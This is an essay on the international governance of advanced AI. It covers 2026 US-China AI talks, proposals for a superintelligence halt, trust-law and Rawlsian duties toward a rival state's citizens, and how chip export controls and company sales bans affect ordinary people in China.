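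Ding welcomes Anthropic's wish for safety talks but thinks tighter chip controls will undermine them, especially if inspectors come to rely on monitoring devices built into chips. He has also warned that the controls push China to make its own chips. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That fits Ding's warning, though Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

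### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The 2026 talks between the United States and China are a modest test of both views. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin new discussions of AI safety. At the time, the United States did not have the lead that Anthropic wants and had no plan to give up its chip controls.

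*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests why Beijing might take part. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Party probably thinks it can control Chinese laboratories, so it has most to fear from an American company that rushes out a new model under pressure from investors. Before the September talks, Chinese state television set two conditions: Washington would have to distinguish real security threats from competition, and American companies would have to obey any rules themselves.

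Bessent, who was to lead the American side, said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Four days later, Amodei published his call to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Within hours, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI needed pacing and made the same pledge. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right".

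None of these pledges limits how fast AI is developed. Amodei explained that pacing would not mean halting training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trump rejected a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in five national polls, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Americans who disagree with the president can at least express their views in polls and vote.

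American and Chinese officials discussed AI around 20 September, and Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments planned to hold the next session by the end of November.

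The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Xi still agreed with Trump that AI needed "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said both sides wanted a human involved in any major military decision. The same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could restrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

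Beijing entered talks without first falling two years behind, and it kept talking as chip controls tightened. This is evidence against the claims that cooperation has to wait for a commanding lead and that chip controls make talks impossible. But the agreements are so limited that neither side has given up anything it valued, and chip controls may matter much more once negotiators ask for inspections.

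As of early December, the incident channel and the dialogue are the only new institutions, and the two governments have announced no limit on how fast companies may train their models. Anthropic's outside evaluators have started work. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and that he also wants Congress to pass three bills on chip controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

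### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed inclusive plan goes much further than a hotline. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They argue that every country has to stop, because if only the United States paused, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and if China paused too, they would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did.

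The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. A hospital in Nairobi or Chengdu could run an existing model on a small machine without inspection, but inspectors would have permanent access to a site like Horinger.

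The plan also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This is its most uncomfortable part, but the limits on training wouldn't work without it. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce what the largest legal run can produce today.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit other powerful countries later, but the plan deliberately keeps the number of decision-makers small. Countries that refused to sign would face export controls and perhaps sanctions, and members could disrupt those countries' AI projects as a last resort. Tegmark's alternative would let each country freely develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes,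 and approve AGI only when its makers could quantify its risk, as the makers of jet engines must. Washington and Beijing would then also be jointly "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following.

Including rival states from the start could leave Brazil or Kenya with two hegemons instead of one. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, already complains that other countries have little say in how AI is built and governed. Two rivals that watch each other might be less dangerous than a single hegemon, especially if Kenya can play them off against each other. But Kenya would lose that advantage on any question where the two agreed.

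### Wider membership

Ryan would give smaller countries a larger part. He proposes that:

- the UN General Assembly start work on how to verify what frontier AI developers are doing
- the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks have a central part in setting standards for testing
- experts in arms control design inspections that can work between governments that distrust each other
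- a body with wider support than any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The last step, creating a body that could stop an American model from going on sale, would be the hardest because it would need the US government's consent, and Trump opposes global rules. Great powers have resisted international controls before, on atomic energy after the American Baruch Plan of 1946 and on biological weapons in 2001. The plan for a two-country halt at least starts with the governments that would have to obey it.

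China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica. When Xi opened it in July 2026, he called for openness, which most observers took to mean open-weight models, and for keeping AI "always under human control". Some experts thought the call for human control might lead to limits on Chinese open-weight models. A hospital that relies on these models therefore cannot count on getting the next one.

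Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, would bring in citizens. They compare the AI race to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but anyone who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare.

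Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and slowing down while the other races 0. If a country thinks the other will keep its word with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). It should slow down if *p* is more than two-thirds, and good inspections could raise *p* that high. But if racing alone is worth 5, it should race whatever it expects the other to do. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he values racing alone more than a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang are right that governments in a stag hunt, as in the first case, can cooperate safely without a world police force, but inspections may not be enough for leaders who would rather have the lead.

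Landemore and Tang think countries need both inspections and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and use the laboratories' own definitions of risk could not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

### Who would speak for people in China

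The inclusive plans are weakest on what they would do for the people of an autocracy. On the Executive Council, China's government would support rules against runaway AI, which could threaten it, but it would have no reason to support rules against reading a patient's messages. The talks so far have likewise covered accidents, cyberattacks and weapons, but neither government has announced anything about surveillance.

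Open membership also tends to weaken standards. A coalition of democracies can require applicants to give up AI-powered repression, but a body that needs China from its first day can do so only if China agrees. The Center for American Progress notes that China is the largest exporter of surveillance equipment. A narrow body has an advantage here, because members of a treaty that deals only with catastrophic accidents don't have to pretend to agree about anything else.

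Inspections could make repression easier. The proposed halt would require tracking chips and the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do forbidden research, and it would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. An engineer who reports a secret project in California can hire a lawyer, but one who does so in Chengdu might go to prison. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that a race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the halt to a race, but the engineer would still need protection in the treaty itself, such as the right to speak to foreign inspectors in private and to leave the country afterwards.

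The three tests give the woman in Chengdu a mixed result under each proposal.

| Proposal | Welfare | Guarantee | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country halt | Less risk of disaster and continued use of today's AI, but perhaps decades without better general AI | Beijing could probably block changes to the treaty, but she could not | Her government |
| Ryan's UN body | Fewer accidents and attacks, if inspections work | Rules that no single bloc controls | Her government, among many |
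| Citizens' assembly | Depends on whether governments listen | None unless governments bind themselves to its decisions | People like her |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open-weight models, while Beijing supports them | She can keep a model she has downloaded | Her government |
| US-China talks so far | Earlier warning of accidents, if officials pass it on | None | Her government |

The halt might deprive her of the drug. It allows specialised AI for medicine, and Tegmark thinks tool AI can provide nearly everything people want from AGI, but if he is wrong about her disease, she would be one of the people who went without a treatment for the sake of everyone's safety. Patients in Lyon and Boston would wait as long as she did, though, whereas under a policy of containment she might wait while they were treated. That is an advantage for anyone who cares about treating people equally,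 even if it would be little comfort to her.

Only the assembly would give a patient in Sichuan a voice separate from the Party's. If its organisers chose 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. But the Chinese government would have to let its citizens take part, and it might object to a plan whose co-author represents Taiwan. Participants would have to return home, so they might repeat the official line or say nothing. Secret ballots and anonymous statements would help. The organisers could also include Chinese people living abroad, who can speak more freely but may want different things from a patient who has never left Sichuan.

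## What impartial trusteeship requires toward a rival state's people

A citizens' assembly might let a woman in Chengdu speak for herself, but whoever held the AI would still have to decide what they owed her. Judges have dealt for centuries with a smaller version of this problem, in which a trustee manages property for several beneficiaries who want different things.

### Even-handedness

A man leaves his savings in trust, with the income going to his widow while she lives and the remainder to his children when she dies. She would prefer shares that pay high dividends, while the children would do better with shares that pay little now and grow. Because no investment is best for everyone, the law gives the trustee a duty of *even-handedness*, or impartiality. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to act impartially,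 with "due regard" to their respective interests.

Trustees can be even-handed without giving everyone an equal share. In the English case *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman*, the trustees of a pension fund used a surplus to help people still at work but gave nothing to those already retired. The pensioners complained, and the courts sided with the trustees. The judges held that trustees may prefer one group to another if they use their power for its proper purpose, consider everything relevant and ignore everything else.

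A coalition acting as an impartial trustee of advanced AI could therefore send a new drug to Lyon before Chengdu because the patients in Lyon were sicker, or because the first factory happened to be in France. It could not do so because the patients in Lyon were its own voters, since citizenship is not a relevant reason for an impartial trustee. A family trust differs in that its terms usually settle which reasons are relevant, and they may openly favour the widow.

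### A trustee whom nobody appointed

An ordinary trust begins when an owner hands over property with instructions, but a coalition of democracies would write its own instructions for models that companies built with their investors' money. The member governments would also owe duties to their own citizens, and some of the trust's beneficiaries would live under a government the coalition was arming against.

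In trust law, someone who meddles with trust property and acts as a trustee without being appointed becomes a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee by his own wrongdoing. Courts hold him to the duties of a real trustee, but the doctrine gives him no authority. A bloc that announced it was managing AI for humanity would be in much the same position, owing duties to the woman in Chengdu without any right to rule her.

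The trusteeship argument works only if the property belonged to someone else in the first place. A baker doesn't hold his bread in trust for the hungry, however much of it he has, and Nvidia's shareholders could say the same about the company's chips. Anyone who thinks the coalition owes something to foreigners needs a reason other than trusteeship.

### Neighbours in one building

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, bases trusteeship on how much states now affect one another. He writes that a state used to resemble a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but is now more like a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families and no way to move out.

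In a 2013 *AJIL Symposium* summary of his argument that states are trustees of humanity, Eyal Benvenisti gives three reasons why governments should consider foreigners. First, people cannot run their own lives if foreign governments keep making decisions that shape those lives. Second, everyone has equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the others an explanation.

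The duties he draws from this are deliberately small. A state must weigh foreigners' interests when it makes policy, give the people it affects a voice in its decisions, and accommodate their interests where it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may also have to accept some losses. It can still put its own citizens first. The duties apply even if other states don't reciprocate, although a state may consider this in a particular decision.

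Under these rules, American officials who wanted to tighten a chip control would first have to find out how the change would affect Chinese patients, hear from Chinese hospitals and publish their reasons. American law exempts export controls from the usual requirement that agencies invite public comment before making a rule, though officials often invite it anyway.

Benvenisti thinks international law already contains elements of trusteeship, such as the right of ships to pass through straits. He also cites a 2012 World Trade Organization ruling, on a complaint by the United States, that China had given up its freedom to restrict exports of certain raw materials when it joined. China's obligation came from a treaty it had signed, and trade treaties make exceptions for security. That is one possible answer to a Chinese lawyer who might ask why minerals should be traded freely when chips are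 not.

In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its advisory opinion on climate change. *Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2026) argues that the opinion supports its theory, because the judges rejected the view that a state's responsibilities are purely domestic. The opinion helps someone in a rival state, such as a woman in Chengdu, only a little, because the judges used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, and advisory opinions don't bind states.

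Colonial powers also called themselves trustees, which is an obvious objection to using the term. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), Benvenisti admits that the history is bad. Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist who taught that the earth belongs to mankind in general, used the same idea to defend European settlement on land that "savages" did not constantly use. Benvenisti still prefers "trusteeship" to "stewardship", because "stewardship" lacks the ugly history that warns people about abuse. He argues that nobody should trust trustees, who are "inherently suspect" and therefore have to prove that they are serving the beneficiary.

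This is a good answer, especially because his duties restrict powerful states and don't license them to intervene anywhere. A more serious problem is that the duties are weak. American officials could listen to a doctor from Chengdu describe her dying patients, then refuse her request with a careful explanation. Selling finished medicines might not harm the bloc, but the bloc would say that selling chips harms it greatly, and it would estimate that harm itself.

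### Power that someone could accept

A *fiduciary* is someone whom the law requires to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee or a guardian. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that international law gives states their power over people on a similar condition. Their *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016) restates the condition as a test of whether everything a state does can be understood as done for the people under its power and in their name.

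The test rests on two prohibitions, one on domination, in Pettit's sense, and one on treating people as mere tools. Torture fails the test whatever its purpose, because no official could claim to be torturing someone on that person's behalf. Compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets limit free expression a little, but a government can justify them to the people they affect, so they pass.

Two policies that both get called "denying AI to China" differ in whether a woman in Chengdu could accept them as done for her. She could accept the coalition's refusal to supply chips that the police would use to run a surveillance system. She could not accept the coalition hiding AI agents in Sichuan's power grid so that it can black out her hospital if Beijing misbehaves. The coalition would be using her safety to put pressure on Beijing, and she would be at the coalition's mercy even if it never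 caused a blackout.

Two other law professors, Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob, object that fiduciary duties don't fit international law. They argue that a true fiduciary has to care about the beneficiary for the right reasons, whereas a state that stops torturing prisoners to win a trade deal has fully complied with human rights law. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that much of private law ignores motives too. On one influential view, its rules simply protect beneficiaries from trustees who would take advantage of their position. International law, they argue, requires a state to be able to justify its actions publicly, whatever its motives. This standard suits an AI coalition because its members' motives will always be mixed.

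The more damaging objection here is that the theory may not cover a rival state's people. William & Mary Law School, where Criddle teaches, describes the book as making states trustees for their own nationals and for foreigners "who are subject to their jurisdiction". The woman in Chengdu is subject to China's jurisdiction. The coalition's members would still have to obey the prohibitions that bind every state, such as those on torture and military aggression, but they might owe her nothing more as trustees.

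The coalition's democracies would owe a Chinese citizen much more if she left China. States have divided the earth's surface among themselves, so a person whose own state persecutes her has nowhere to go unless another state lets her in. Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude that states must jointly protect such people and may never send them back. An engineer who had told foreign inspectors about a secret AI project would have a strong claim under this rule if he could get out of China.

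The distinction between jurisdiction and power would also matter less as the coalition grew stronger. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate terms to people in Chengdu without claiming jurisdiction over them, and it would then be odd to say that it owed them nothing. But they would also find it hardest to make the coalition meet its obligations when it had that much power.

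### Rawls and the outlaw state

The American philosopher John Rawls would not have called the coalition a trustee. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of a foreign policy for liberal societies, he treats peoples as free, equal and entitled to run their own affairs. He does think that well-ordered peoples must help societies whose poverty or history prevents them from supporting decent institutions. But their help must not be paternalistic, and the duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still fairly poor.

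Rawls withdraws much of this respect from *outlaw states*, regimes that refuse to follow a reasonable law of peoples. Some would go to war because it served their interests, and others violate basic human rights at home. Liberal peoples don't have to tolerate these states. They may publicly expose the regimes' cruelties, refuse them economic help, keep them out of arrangements that benefit everyone else and, in grave cases, intervene by force. Rawls never says whether China is an outlaw state. The repression in Xinjiang violates rights on his short list of human rights, so he could probably have supported keeping the best chips from Beijing.

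Rawls is much stricter about what may be done to the people. Even in a just war, he distinguishes between an outlaw state's leaders and officials, its soldiers, and its civilians. The civilians did not organise the war, and their government has often kept them ignorant and fed them propaganda, so nobody may attack them directly. A liberal people should also fight in a way that shows the enemy's population what kind of peace it wants. Rawls includes the means of subsistence in the human right to life, which would rule out starving a population to change its government and arguably also cutting off its insulin.

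Rawls allows direct attacks on civilians only in a *supreme emergency*. He thought that Britain may have faced one when it stood alone against Nazi Germany, but that the United States did not when it bombed Hiroshima. People who expect an AI-enabled dictatorship to last forever might think that they face one too, and the exception could then undo the rule against attacking civilians. Rawls's examples count against them, because the emergency he had in mind was a war in progress against an enemy already close to victory, whereas they would be acting on a forecast about the models of 2028.

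Critics such as the philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge object that Rawls gives peoples the moral standing that belongs to persons. He derives his principles by imagining representatives who negotiate without knowing how large or rich their own society is, but only liberal and "decent" peoples have a representative. If China is an outlaw state, no one represents a woman in Chengdu when the others decide what they may do to her government. The resulting principles protect her from attack but give her no claim on the benefits of AI. Rawls's defenders answer that he kept the terms thin so that societies with very different values could accept them, but that doesn't give her a reason to be content with so little.

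### A coalition that has to answer for its forecasts

None of the three provides much of a way to catch a coalition that has misjudged. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, provides one for a harder case than chips. It proposes a multi-stage procedure for deciding when a state may attack to stop a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Buchanan and Keohane wrote soon after the invasion of Iraq. They care about the basic rights of all persons, though they let a state give limited priority to its own people.

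1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review by an impartial body.
3. After the war, the reviewers check whether its claims were accurate and its force proportionate.
4. If they find against it, it pays a penalty. If they find in its favour, the states that opposed it may have to pay.
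5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own checks before and after.

The proposal also includes safeguards against cheating. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so it could deposit assets beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 settlement that ended the hostage crisis. It might veto the reviewers' report, so the Council could agree at the start to treat votes on the report as procedural votes, which nobody can veto. A state that had occupied a country without justification would lose most of its power to make decisions there but would still have to provide food and medical care.

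*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, objects that they never explain why a state is liable to be attacked for aggression it has not yet committed. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, complains that such proposals neglect the people of the invaded state, who cannot know whether the invader will respect their rights and have every reason to resent it. He considers how the Iraq war would have gone under the proposed rules and concludes that they would not have done enough to prevent the harm that followed it.

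In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane are sceptical about letting a democratic coalition authorise force, an idea they had earlier supported. Democratic leaders answer to their own citizens, so they may give too little weight to harm suffered by the foreigners they intend to help. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance, and it might ruin cooperation on trade and climate. All these doubts apply to a coalition holding advanced AI. Buchanan and Keohane instead propose contracts in which an elected government authorises chosen foreign states to intervene if someone overthrows it by force. People who have never had an elected government could not use these contracts.

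Chip controls are much milder than war and easier to justify, but they are also preventive, because they burden people now to stop a harm that officials expect later. The procedure for preventive war would therefore carry over fairly well. Before tightening a control, the coalition could deposit money with a third party and publish a forecast, for example that the measure will keep a certain kind of surveillance system out of police hands for two years and delay no cancer treatment. Three years later, reviewers from other countries would check both claims, and if the second was false, the deposit would pay for patients' care. Objectors would also face a penalty for false claims, for example if Beijing had sworn that a shipment was for hospitals and inspectors found the chips in a police data centre.

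Whether the deposit could bind the bloc depends on its size relative to what the bloc could gain by exaggerating a threat. Suppose the bloc would gain $30 billion, and reviewers have an even chance of finding out. The deposit then has to exceed $60 billion for exaggeration to be unprofitable on average. A deposit that large is conceivable for a single round of chip controls. If AI becomes the main source of economic and military power, as Amodei expects, the gains from exaggeration could run to trillions of dollars, and no government would deposit enough. A bloc with a decisive strategic advantage could also take its money back.

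Review of this kind could therefore discipline a coalition like the one Amodei describes in its early years, while it still needed chips, customers and goodwill from other countries, but not once it needed nothing from anyone. So the members would have to give up something early that they couldn't easily recover. Forethought's kill switches are the right kind of device, but only founders would hold them. Giving Brazil or India a switch would protect outsiders better, though it would also give one more government the chance to misuse it.

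### Seven conditions

Put together, these writers support seven conditions for a bloc that claims to hold AI in trust for a rival state's people.

1. It gives their lives equal weight when it decides what risks to impose on them. Criddle and Fox-Decent's principle that like cases deserve like treatment supports this, and so does Benvenisti's premise of equal moral worth.
2. It separates the people from the regime, and for each measure it works out how much of the burden will fall on ordinary people. Rawls's three groups are the model.
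3. It guarantees that it will not attack them or interfere with what they depend on, except as far as self-defence requires. This follows from the ban on domination, and from Rawls's protection of civilians.
4. It lets them have essential benefits, such as medicines, whatever their government's politics. Benvenisti supports this where it costs the bloc nothing, and Rawls's right to subsistence covers the most basic goods.
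5. It gives them someone who speaks for them and not for their government. Benvenisti's duty to hear the people whom a policy affects requires at least this.
6. It submits to review by outsiders who can impose a penalty. Buchanan and Keohane supply the method, and Criddle and Fox-Decent expect states that cannot settle a dispute to accept an impartial judge.
7. It sets an end date for its special powers. Rawls's cut-off point supports this by analogy, and Buchanan and Keohane think that a legitimate institution must be able to revise its goals and the terms on which it answers to others.

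The first condition is the least widely accepted, because Benvenisti, Buchanan and Keohane all let a government favour its own citizens to some extent. Suppose a chip ban makes war less likely and so saves 20,000 lives in the bloc and 30,000 in China, but also delays treatments, and 60,000 Chinese patients die as a result. If every life counts equally, the ban saves 50,000 lives and loses 60,000, so it isn't justified. If the bloc counts a Chinese life as half of one of its own, the ban saves the equivalent of 35,000 lives and loses 30,000, so it looks justified. The same is true whenever the bloc counts a Chinese life as less than two-thirds of one of its own.

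Suppose the bloc exempts medicines and medical computing, and deaths from delay fall to 10,000. Then the ban does more good than harm whether a foreign life counts fully or hardly at all. People who disagree about how much to favour their compatriots can still agree on the exemption, as long as it doesn't let through so many chips that the ban no longer prevents war.

Neither of the two main plans was written as a trust, and a strategy essay naturally has less detail than a draft treaty. But both authors say the whole world should benefit, so it is fair to judge their plans against the list.

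| Condition | Amodei's coalition (June 2026) | Forethought's design |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for lives | Not stated. Mutual defence covers members only | Not stated. Money and votes mostly follow investment |
| People separate from regime | Partly. He condemns governments, but the denial of chips falls on everyone | Partly. It ignores a country's politics, but one illegal training run costs the whole population its AI trade |
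| No attack or interference | No promise to non-members | Partly. It promises to respect sovereignty, but the founders can withdraw the promise |
| Essential benefits | No. He mentions developing countries but promises rival populations nothing | Partly. Any country in good standing can buy, but one that loses its standing cannot, even for medicine |
| Someone to speak for them | No | No. At most, their government has a small say |
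| Outside review | No. The checks he proposes are domestic | No. The founders judge, and only they hold the kill switches |
| End date | No | Mostly. It expires five years after AGI or in 2045, with no rule for failed talks |

Forethought does better on three of the seven conditions and worse on none. Its biggest advantage is that a government can qualify by what it does with AI, without first becoming a democracy. But the conditions depend on one another. A promise not to attack is worth less when the promisor alone decides whether the other side has forfeited it, so the lack of review weakens every condition above it in the table. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the plan's value to a monopoly on AGI development and to stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Both might make people in Chengdu safer without giving them a claim on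 anyone.

Amodei's plan could meet more of the conditions without giving up its main aim. He writes that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and that each needs checks. At home, he suggests that a legal review panel or the courts might control an off switch for autonomous weapons. Foreigners can't vote a government out as its own citizens can, so there is at least as much reason to check how it uses AI against them. He also wants the disadvantages of staying outside the coalition to be "clear", which is compatible with the fourth condition only if they fall on the government and not on the clinics.

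The third condition is the hardest for any alliance to accept. Members that want to deter an invasion of Taiwan can't promise never to strike China, but they could promise not to be the first to use AI against hospitals, water supplies and civilian power stations. The laws of war already protect hospitals, but a specific pledge would also cover hidden access to those systems in peacetime.

A bloc that failed several of these tests might still deserve to survive. Buchanan and Keohane think an unjust institution can still have *legitimacy*, the right to make rules and expect others to follow them. To have it, the institution must not persistently violate basic rights, must do more good than the world could manage without it, and must act roughly in line with its professed goals. The distinction between justice and legitimacy helps Forethought, which admits that its list of founders is unjust.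 But the last requirement is much harder to meet for a coalition that promises to serve all of humanity than for one that promises only to protect its members.

### A trustee that competes with its beneficiary

Even a coalition that met all seven conditions would have a conflict of interest that no ordinary court would accept. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King made him give up the lease and its profits, although the child could never have had it. He reasoned that trustees would renew few leases for their beneficiaries if they could keep the ones they failed to renew. Two centuries later, in *Re Thomson*, an English judge stopped the executor of a yacht broker's will from opening a rival brokerage while he was responsible for the dead man's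 business.

An AI coalition would do both on a far larger scale. Its members would profit when Chinese companies failed and, by their own account, would be safer if China stayed behind. Whenever they had to decide whether a shipment to Chengdu was too dangerous, they would gain by deciding that it was. They might be sincere. Lord King did not accuse the trustee of fraud either, and the rule is strict because nobody can verify a trustee's motives.

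Trust law allows a trustee to have a conflict of interest if the beneficiaries understand it and consent. The coalition could not rely on such consent here, because Beijing would not let anyone ask the people of Sichuan, and people with no other supplier of advanced AI can't consent very freely.

A better reply from supporters is that the conflict of interest is unavoidable. Every state that could hold frontier AI has rivals, and a Chinese trustee would have the same conflict over patients in Taipei or Boston. The United Nations has no comparable data centres. Courts face a similar problem when every judge has a stake in a case. In *United States v. Will* (1980), American federal judges ruled on a case about their own pay because otherwise nobody would have heard it. But necessity excuses a conflict only when nobody else can make the decision, and others could make many of the decisions the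 coalition would make.

Criddle and Fox-Decent would add that states are not private trustees. States already have to balance duties to their own people against duties to foreigners, for example when they detain suspected terrorists or admit refugees, and nobody concludes that they should have no prisons or borders. Benvenisti answers that the purpose of calling someone a trustee is to place them under suspicion. Both replies are reasonable, and both imply a need for closer supervision than either AI plan provides.

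The most practical reply is to take decisions away from the coalition where it has a conflict of interest. A trustee with an interest in one question can let a court or an independent trustee decide it and keep responsibility for the rest. The coalition could let a panel from countries with no frontier AI companies decide which goods count as medical and whether a rival has broken the rules. The panel's members would need long fixed terms and their own guaranteed supply of computing power, so that the coalition couldn't win their votes with chips. This would resolve the case of the drug for Chengdu but not that of the most advanced chips, because no coalition member is likely to let Kenya or Uruguay decide whether China gets those, so the coalition would still be judging its own competitor.

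The coalition's leaders could instead stop calling it a trustee. They could say that it exists to protect its members, that it will not harm civilians in rival states or keep medicines from them, and that it does not claim to act on those civilians' behalf. Rawls would probably have preferred this. The woman in Chengdu would lose little if these limits were firm and someone outside the coalition could enforce them, but the coalition could no longer claim to serve all of humanity.

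## Denying AI to a government without depriving its people

A coalition could promise never to keep medicines from patients in Chengdu. But its main way of restraining their government is to withhold chips, models and rented computing power, and hospitals, schools and small companies want the same things the police do.

### How denial works

Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Six weeks earlier, Chhabra urged the Senate to resist such sales. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists some of the conditions. The chips must add up to no more than half the computing power shipped to American customers, they must not go to armed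 forces, military intelligence or weapons makers, and the buyer must check who uses them remotely. A hospital could meet these conditions, and an ordinary police force might too, unless it was already on a list of banned buyers, as Xinjiang's police have been since 2019.

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could legally rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on chips rented in Southeast Asia.

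A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone in the world who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is, so the rule covers a clinic in Singapore owned by a Chinese group. BIS guidance published in May (BIS, 2026) applies the same test to sales of the chips themselves. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

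"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of Huawei's site at Horinger. That is too few to train a frontier model, but it might be enough to run a medical service. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and a consultation takes 5,000 tokens, then 760 chips could handle about 13 million consultations a day. However, all the Chinese customers of a data centre seem to share the limit, and an operator that has to identify them may find it simpler to turn them all away.

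The rule also affects countries it doesn't target. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that sellers now need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials see a higher risk there that someone will pass the chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can.

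AI companies can shut people out on their own initiative. Anthropic already barred customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from its commercial services, and in September 2025 it widened the ban, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended it to organisations anywhere that companies from those places control, including any in which they own more than half. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that no American AI company had done this before.

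Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force Chinese-owned companies to share data and help the intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. That is a reasonable worry about ByteDance, but a weaker reason to cut off a dental practice in Kuala Lumpur that a Chinese investor bought last year. Anthropic also gives the commercial reason that Chinese-owned firms could use its models to compete with American ones, but it doesn't mention hospitals.

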